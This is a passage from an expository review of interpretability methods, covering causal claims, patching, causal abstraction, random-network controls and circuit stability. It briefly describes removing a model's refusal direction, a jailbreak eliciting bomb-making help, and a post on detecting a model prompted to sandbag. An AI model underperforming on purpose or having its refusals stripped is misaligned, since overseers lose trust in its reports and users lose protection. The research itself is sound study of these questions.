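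Their approach also has practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that single neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but could steer models about as well as trained methods do. However, knowing that a neuron adds "John" doesn't explain how the model determined that John was the right answer. Shone and Dunlap found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of them related to the fact in some way, so the explanation depends on how those neurons work together.

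Working out how parts depend on one another can require experiments on several of them at once. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. One side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either side could therefore maintain the activity, and the connection between them allowed one to restore the other. A label such as "predicts a movement to the left" would have fitted the same neurons under all three possibilities.

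## Testing causes by changing a model's internal activity

The mouse experiment was informative because each possible arrangement would have produced a different result. Interventions on a language model are often harder to interpret, because a single change in its behaviour can fit several accounts of what the altered part does. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the causal ladder, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, to work out how much each kind of experiment supports.

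### Three kinds of causal question

The ladder's three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. If patients who take a certain drug recover more often, that is an association, and it could arise because healthier patients are more likely to get the drug. A trial that assigns the drug at random tests an intervention by measuring whether giving people the drug raises the recovery rate. The trial's averages don't show whether one patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it, which is a counterfactual question. In general, evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher rung.

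Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal. Let *h* be the activity at some layer and *y* whether the model refuses. The question about association is whether knowing *h* helps to predict *y*:

$$p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$$

A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might detect something else, such as an aggressive tone, that both changes *h* and leads to a refusal by another route.

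For the second rung, the researcher sets the activity to a chosen value and compares the refusal rate with the usual one:

$$p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h:=\tilde h))\quad\text{against}\quad p(y)$$

The "do" marks a value the researcher has imposed. If the rate changes, the researcher can conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may disappear on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.

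The third rung concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak worked and the model explained how to build a bomb. A researcher could ask what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse that same prompt. The answer holds for that run. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs an account of how the variables inside the model depend on one another.

Counterfactuals seem much easier to test in a network than in a patient, since anyone with the weights can run the same prompt again with one thing changed. *PLOT* (2026) describes copying activity from one input into another as an intervention, and its result as a counterfactual outcome for that particular input. Yet Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable. These positions can both be right, because researchers can find out what the model would have said if certain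 numbers in its internal activity had been different, but they usually want to know, for example, what it would have said if it had not recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, they first have to show that changing those numbers changes only the model's recognition of harm.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

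### What the refusal direction establishes

The refusal direction is a good case for the ladder because the interventions on it are so simple. If *v* is the direction, with length 1, a researcher can add to the activity along it or remove that activity altogether:

$$h'=h+\alpha v\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

The number *α* sets the strength and sign of the push. Arditi and colleagues used this method to make a chat model refuse more often or less often, which gave them evidence on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues accept that such results establish a means of control. They don't accept the further claim, often made about such work, that the model has an internal variable for refusal and that *v* is that variable. The direction may mix several concepts, and the push may change the output through a process that seldom operates without the intervention.

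The case for a refusal variable would be stronger if the direction also worked on very different prompts, affected refusal and little else, and combined with the model's other computations as such a variable should. Some evidence from a related method suggests that changing refusal can also harm other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), researchers amplified autoencoder features that mediate refusal. The model resisted more jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, but did worse on several benchmarks, even when the inputs were safe and had no apparent connection to refusal.

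These features may affect behavior other than refusal, or amplifying any feature that much may push the model's activity outside its normal range and disrupt later computation. One way to investigate is to set the feature to a value it reaches on a real prompt. If performance on unrelated tasks still fell, excessive amplification would be a less likely explanation.

### How much of an effect comes back

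Patching does exactly this, because the replacement values come from a real run of the model. Researchers usually report the result as the share of a lost effect that the patch restores:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

"Clean" is the measurement on the run that shows the behaviour, "corrupted" is the measurement on the run that lacks it, and "patched" is the measurement on the corrupted run after the researcher has copied in some activity from the clean run. For the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the measurement could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If this difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt, and 2 on the Colosseum prompt with one patch, the patch has restored (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 75%, of the effect.

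The same patch restores a larger share on other measures. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, these scores would correspond to probabilities for Paris of about 98%, 2% and 88%, so the patch would have restored 90% of the lost probability. If the researcher only counted whether the model's top answer was Paris, the restored share would be 100%. Hu and colleagues cite findings by Zhang and Nanda that patching results vary with the measure and with how the researcher corrupts the input. A restored share therefore means little unless the researcher specifies both.

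One also cannot add up the shares of different parts. Suppose two attention heads both carry the landmark's identity and either alone is enough. Patching either head restores the whole effect, so their shares sum to 200%. If the model instead needs both heads, patching only one may restore none of the effect.

Running the experiment in the other direction helps to distinguish these cases. The researcher copies activity from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run and checks whether the right answer disappears. If two heads are interchangeable, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, which shows that that head isn't necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend using both directions, following earlier advice by Heimersheim and Nanda. They point out that a successful patch shows only that changing a part is enough to shift the output, but people often describe that part as the mechanism,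 as if the model had no other.

### Causal relevance and causal role

A single ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a part of the model without showing what that part does. If a model stops refusing when a researcher ablates an attention head, the head might detect harm, carry that information to the end of the prompt, or raise the score of "Sorry". It might also do something the model needs to understand any request. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the part performs.

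Ablation can also mismeasure a part's contribution. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model often compensate for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and Hu and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's finding that its extent varies across inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. After a researcher ablates it, a later head adds 2 points more than usual, so the score falls by only 1. Judging by the final score alone, a researcher would conclude that the first head contributed 1 point. If the later head compensated fully, the first would seem to contribute nothing.

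One safeguard is to measure what each head adds to the residual stream before and after the ablation. The first head's contribution then disappears while the later head's grows, and the difference between the expected and actual loss estimates the repair.

An ablation can exaggerate a part's role too. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down immediately. If they destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the breakdown is weaker evidence about the region's own function than it appears. A language model can't recover over several days, but ablation can similarly leave its later layers with activity unlike anything they received in training.

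A part's effects can help to correct its label, as with the neuron that adds "John". In an example from Anthropic, two features seemed to be about the colour blue. The passages that activated the first feature and its effects on later parts of the model fitted better with red, green and blue as a group, the three channels that computers use to specify colours. The second was consistently about naming blue, and only inhibiting that one changed the model's answer, from "blue" to "red".

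Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation they think a part performs, and then derive where an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. Researchers who claim that a location holds the sum of the first two numbers can predict the exact wrong answer the model will give after a particular change, while those who claim that a head is important for addition can predict only that ablating it will impair the model somewhat.

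### Matching a network to an algorithm

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method, which they illustrate with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To test whether the network does the same, they first write the procedure as a small causal model with an intermediate variable:

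$$S=x+y,\qquad \text{output}=S+z$$

Next they propose an alignment, which pairs *S* with a location *L* in the network, such as a group of neurons. They test the pairing with an interchange intervention. They take a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, they replace the base's value of *S*, which is 3, with the source's value, 9. The output should then be 9 + 3 = 12.

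They make the corresponding patch in the network by copying the activity at *L* from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed one test. The first input sums to 6 and the second to 15, so 12 is not the correct answer for either, and random damage is as unlikely an explanation here as it was for "Sacramento".

One such test does not rule out every other explanation. With these two inputs, the answer would also be 12 if *L* held *y* + *z* or *x* + *z*, because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A source of (2, 4, 7) would give a different answer for each of the three sums.

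| What the location holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| *x* alone | 9 | 7 |
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 9 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 11 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 13 |

If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and another location passes the corresponding tests for *z*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's details but gives the right result for every intervention it describes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the requirement as an equation:

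$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i))=\mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *N* is the network, *A* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *ω* translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. A researcher can run the network with the intervention and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. Both procedures therefore give the same result.

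Few networks match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. For a set *D* of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf 1\left[N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)=A_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b)\right]$$

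The bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't.

A network need not keep *S* in a separate group of neurons, so a later method, distributed alignment search, looks for a subspace instead. It learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses these tools on Llama, Meta's family of open models, and concludes that it handles cyclic concepts, such as days of the week, with ordinary base-10 addition rather than by counting round a circle.

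In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. They then searched each of its 12 layers for subspaces that held the separate numbers or their sums. Up to layer 4, they could find *x*, *y* and *z* separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, no partial sum matched perfectly, though *x* + *y* matched better than *x* + *z* or *y* + *z*. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use *x* but not *z* when it processes *y*.

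These intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm is mostly right, or could be completely misleading, if 70% of the interventions succeed. The model might use the algorithm on 70% of inputs, or use another method that often gives the same answers. A perfect score can also be uninformative. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is *x* + *y* + *z* scored 100% at every layer, because it doesn't specify how the model reaches the total.

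Pîslar and colleagues respond by letting different algorithms cover different inputs, and reporting how many inputs the non-trivial algorithms cover at a given accuracy. On a Boolean logic task, one combination of algorithms covered 75% of inputs with perfect accuracy, while no single algorithm covered more than half. The combination describes the model better, but a program grouped the inputs by which algorithm scored well on them. This leaves unexplained why the model would treat those groups differently.

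### When any network matches any algorithm

A rotation is a modest way of redescribing activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires such modesty, however, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

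- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that most networks of interest roughly satisfy these conditions, though they acknowledge exceptions to the second and third.

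The three-number task shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose a network has memorised the answer to every sum and never computes *x* + *y*. Since every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input and relabel its activations so that one part appears to contain *x* + *y*. After a researcher swaps that part, the mapping has to turn the new labels back into activations. Some pattern of activations produces each possible output, so the mapping can select one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network therefore matches the algorithm perfectly under this mapping, even though the mapping does the addition.

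Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items have the same relation, where the answer is "same" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the match between a small network and an algorithm that first compares the items within each pair grew much worse in the third layer. With non-linear mappings, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. A non-linear mapping also reached a match of over 80% on an untrained network with random parameters.

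They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm identifies the repeated name and then outputs the other one. They tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

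In practice, the mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained didn't match every algorithm. An algorithm that copied the first item scored around 50% on the comparison task with every mapping they used, and further experiments suggested that the mapping network was too small. More importantly, when they trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it with other names, the match was poor. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists for the inputs in question, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

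### Why the mapping needs restrictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise an old philosophical problem in this result. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that almost anything implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed. One reply was to require that the system's causal relations also match the computation's, but Sutter and colleagues showed that this requirement isn't enough to solve the problem.

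Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementation, since even a contrived mapping would in principle let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is explanatory, because people rarely want an explanation only for the cases they have already examined. For example, a child might be able to say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should also be able to do it with arrows, if they can tell up from down. A mapping that works like a lookup table for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

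On this view, a mapping must use parts native to the network, meaning parts into which the network would also place new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would handle new versions of a task, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two others is changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Such predictive success is better evidence for a restriction on mappings than the restriction's simplicity alone.

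Researchers still disagree about how strict the restriction should be. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts non-linearly, in which case a linear search would miss them. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree about some small networks but wrote in 2025 that they knew of no non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. In the Pythia experiments, even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, a sign that the mappings had learned part of the task themselves. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) considers a different restriction, in which each concept has its own block of learned coordinates and changing the block has to correspond to changing the concept.

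The claim that a model uses an algorithm therefore requires high interchange intervention accuracy, but, as Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. It is much stronger evidence if the researcher chose a simple mapping in advance and then tested it on inputs of a new kind. Testing on new sentences that reused the old names wouldn't have exposed the failure that Sutter and colleagues found.

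### Wrong answers after a harmful statement

Most studies of large models combine a few interventions with an argument about what else could explain the results, rather than testing a complete algorithm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a compact example in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, a preliminary report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer about Dallas.

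They wrote 129 two-choice questions and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. A model that deliberately gave the wrong answer every time would have scored 0%, and one that guessed would have scored about 50%. The score alone doesn't show whether Haiku was close to guessing throughout or reliably wrong on about half the questions.

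One possible explanation is that the harmful statement changes which answer the model represents as true. Goel and colleagues measured a feature that is normally active on correct answers. The feature was less active after a harmful statement, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct answer than on the incorrect one. This is evidence against the explanation if the feature is a fair indicator of what the model represents as true.

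Another possibility is that the model selects the correct answer as usual and something in the last layers reverses the choice. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads find the correct answer and copy its letter forward. If the reversal happened later, these heads would still attend mainly to the correct answer. They often didn't, so the interference had to come earlier.

To find it, the researchers looked at what determines the heads' attention. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies more from positions where the two match well. Features contribute to both, so researchers can calculate how much any pair of features raises or lowers the match. Normally, a query-side feature for needing an answer combines with the key-side feature for a correct answer to draw attention to the right option.

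After a harmful statement, another feature is active on the query side. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because in other texts it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It had almost no interaction with the feature for correct answers, which the researchers had expected it to work against. Instead, it lowered the match with features that detect harmful phrases. At a typical head, this effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The two influences compete, so the options get similar amounts of attention, and the wrong one often gets slightly more.

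So far this evidence is about what is active and how the weights combine it. The intervention was to steer the "refuse and redirect" feature downwards, which raised accuracy to 93%, or 120 questions. By the same arithmetic as for patching,

$$\frac{93-48.1}{100-48.1}=\frac{44.9}{51.9}\approx 0.87$$

Steering this single feature thus undid about 87% of the loss, a net gain of 58 of the 67 questions. The researchers got the same result when they altered only the query side of some heads in the middle layers, and attention shifted back towards the correct answers. This narrower test matters more than the size of the effect because changing only these queries shouldn't have been enough if the feature had worked mainly in another way, such as by making the model less willing to answer at all.

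A test from the key side gave a mixed result. If harm detection draws attention away from an option, making the wrong option seem more harmful should help the right one. When the researchers did this, accuracy rose to 81%, recovering 63% of the loss. Their account also suggests that weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option should help, but it didn't do so consistently. They think harm detection may be spread over more features and layers. They also found that activity outside their list of features interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't worked out.

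The study reaches the second rung of the ladder. It supports the claim that suppressing this feature restores most of Haiku's accuracy on such questions. It also goes beyond causal relevance by proposing a role for the feature and testing some of the consequences. For an individual question, comparing the answers with and without steering also shows how the model would have answered after that edit. This may differ from how it would have answered if it had not detected harm, because nobody has shown that the edit changes only harm detection.

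Goel and colleagues chose the feature by its activity on these questions and then steered it on the same questions, so new questions would be a harder test. They don't report adding the feature to questions without a harmful statement, which would show whether the feature alone can cause the errors. They found similar interactions when users asked for a diagnosis or for help with a fake invoice, but these are only hints that the mechanism is more general. The base model, the version of Haiku before its final training, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. The researchers don't know whether the final training created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

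They also report no trial in which they steered an unrelated feature by the same amount. Such a trial can show whether an effect depends on the feature chosen. The LessWrong post *can sae steering reveal sandbagging* describes a model prompted to underperform. Steering features related to expertise or truthfulness recovered some of its lost accuracy, but so did steering a feature for Japanese emoticons.

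## Ruling out chance findings and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional scenes. Scanners divide a brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 voxels that respond to nothing and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass.

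In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. They produced a simple case by giving BERT, an older language model, random parameters, so that it had learned nothing, and running it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for the number of tests should remove these correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

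The probe's success is less strange than the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. A network with random parameters is a fixed function, so a word like "wonderful" produces similar activations each time it occurs, and a probe can learn to recognise them. The information is real, but it comes from the sentence and the probe's own training.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several random versions of those models. In one version, they redrew every parameter at random but kept the mean and variance of each set of weights. In another, they kept the learned embeddings and randomised the rest. A third was the model before its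 first training step. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that repeated tokens no longer shared an embedding.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each feature from passages where it was active. They then gave the describing model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. A feature's score is the probability of ranking a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the fresh-noise control stayed near 0.5. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

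The examples suggest why the scores were so similar. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant people who train others or a pair of shoes. A feature for a single word gets a high score because anyone told to look for that word can predict the feature's activity very well.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

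$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token *i*. The result is 0 if a feature responds to only one token, and it rises as the activity spreads. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. The trained models also had some features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is evidence of learned computation only if a random network scores much lower. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

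Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, they fixed all the feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could move during training, but only within a set distance of their random starting points. If the usual tests detect meaningful features, a fully trained autoencoder should do much better than these. The main results were close:

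| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most here because it involves interventions, which many researchers use to settle doubts about descriptions. But a "partly random" baseline can still learn a lot. In the third baseline, a direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough for one that starts at right angles to a real feature to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

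A test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the most common features, which contribute most to the reconstruction. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary contains the true features. This problem is separate from disagreement between two dictionaries.

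### When several explanations fit

When a network does contain a mechanism and several explanations of it fit the evidence equally well, a random control can't show which is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would single out one value for it. Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the experiments available. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will.

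Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in the dead-salmon paper. A network receives an input of 0 or 1 and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. The output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. The circuit containing only A passes, and so does the one containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit can't settle the matter, since both have one part. Setting one part to 1 while the input is 0 does settle it:

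| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a large model, researchers rarely know which experiment will separate the candidate explanations, or even what all the candidates are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how many candidates there can be. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or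 the reverse.

The researchers tested every possible circuit in this network by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave every answer correctly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the activations at every step. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, searching the network for places that matched either of two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

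A single neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If a researcher counts anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate. With a threshold of 0.7, it is an AND gate. The number of possible readings multiplies with each neuron that allows such a choice. The totals also include trivial differences, since a circuit with one extra, idle connection counts as a separate circuit. They therefore overstate the number of really different explanations, but there are still perfect matches for two different algorithms.

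The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from the algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to do many things at once, so it may be less ambiguous than its size suggests, but nobody can count its circuits to check. In a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the small final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

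### Circuits that change with the sample

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so researchers estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the resulting circuits vary. The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, as in the example of Juana and Kristi, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one.

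They compared circuits by the overlap between their sets of connections, *E*:

$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

The researchers scored the overlap between circuits from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They repeated the search on 100 sets of prompts, each drawn at random from the original set, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. The average overlap was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.799 when they reworded the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new ones, though the rewording test left out the verb task.

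Much of the variation starts with the individual connections. When the researchers measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a popular fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average effect. Connections are then kept or dropped according to a cut-off, so a small difference in score can determine whether a connection is included.

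The search settings mattered even more. For the task about years, two reasonable choices of settings gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections in the same Llama model. Each circuit reproduced the model's answer on about 80% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this, but the overlap would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

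These results don't prove that the circuits are unidentifiable, because some of the variation could come from small samples or poor approximations, which researchers can improve. The overlap measure also weights all connections equally, so a circuit could have a stable core even if its other connections change. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. By that standard, a single published circuit diagram with no measure of its stability is hard to interpret.

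### Two mechanisms for combining permutations

The contradictory accounts mentioned earlier, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, concern combining permutations, a task that mathematicians understand completely. A permutation is a way of rearranging items, and performing two in turn gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. Both teams trained networks with a single hidden layer to take a pair and name the combined permutation, then asked how the networks did it.

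Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. A network that had learned these matrices could combine two permutations by multiplying their matrices.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same architecture and found a different mechanism. A coset is a set of permutations with something in common, such as all those that put item 5 in place 1. Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two permutations, applied in turn, put item 5 in place 1. The first moves item 5 to some place, and the second moves the contents of some place into place 1. Item 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when those two places are the same.

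The neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the first permutation puts the item. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which place the second permutation draws from. The sum is zero only if the places match. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With 25 such checks, one for each combination of item and place, the network can identify the whole permutation.

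Both accounts were based on close study of the weights and activations, and Stander and colleagues also tested theirs with causal experiments. They wrote that even in such a simple setting, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices from the first account act on a small set of special vectors in the weights, and each matrix merely swaps those vectors around. For permutations of four items, for example, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Knowing which vector goes where is also knowing which coset a permutation belongs to, so each team had seen one side of the same structure. In this account, a group of neurons gives each candidate answer *z* for the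 inputs *x* and *y* the score

$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,b'}b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big]$$

Here *ρ* gives the matrix of a permutation, *b* and *b′* run over the special vectors, and *a* is a fixed vector. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If *z* is the right answer, the permutation inside *ρ* moves nothing. Each vector then lines up best with itself, which would give the largest penalties, but those terms drop out because *b* − *b′* is zero. The right answer therefore tends to get the highest score, and Wu and colleagues prove that for some representations it always does.

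A more elegant explanation isn't necessarily truer, so they used compact proofs to compare how much accuracy each explanation could guarantee. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and its guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. The program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in that network. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the right answer's lead, the program has proved that the real network also gives the right answer.

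Trying all 14,400 pairs would also give the network's accuracy, without any explanation. A good explanation should save work by showing which cases are alike. With Wu and colleagues' account, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on five items. With either earlier account alone, they couldn't get a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair.

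This is better evidence than a good fit, because a plausible explanation that leaves out important parts of the computation can't support a strong guarantee. But the evidence is incomplete. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be wrong, or the program's estimate of the possible error may be too cautious. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proofs for their rivals' accounts, and someone else might find better proofs. A third explanation might also support an equally strong guarantee.

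### An explanation as an estimate

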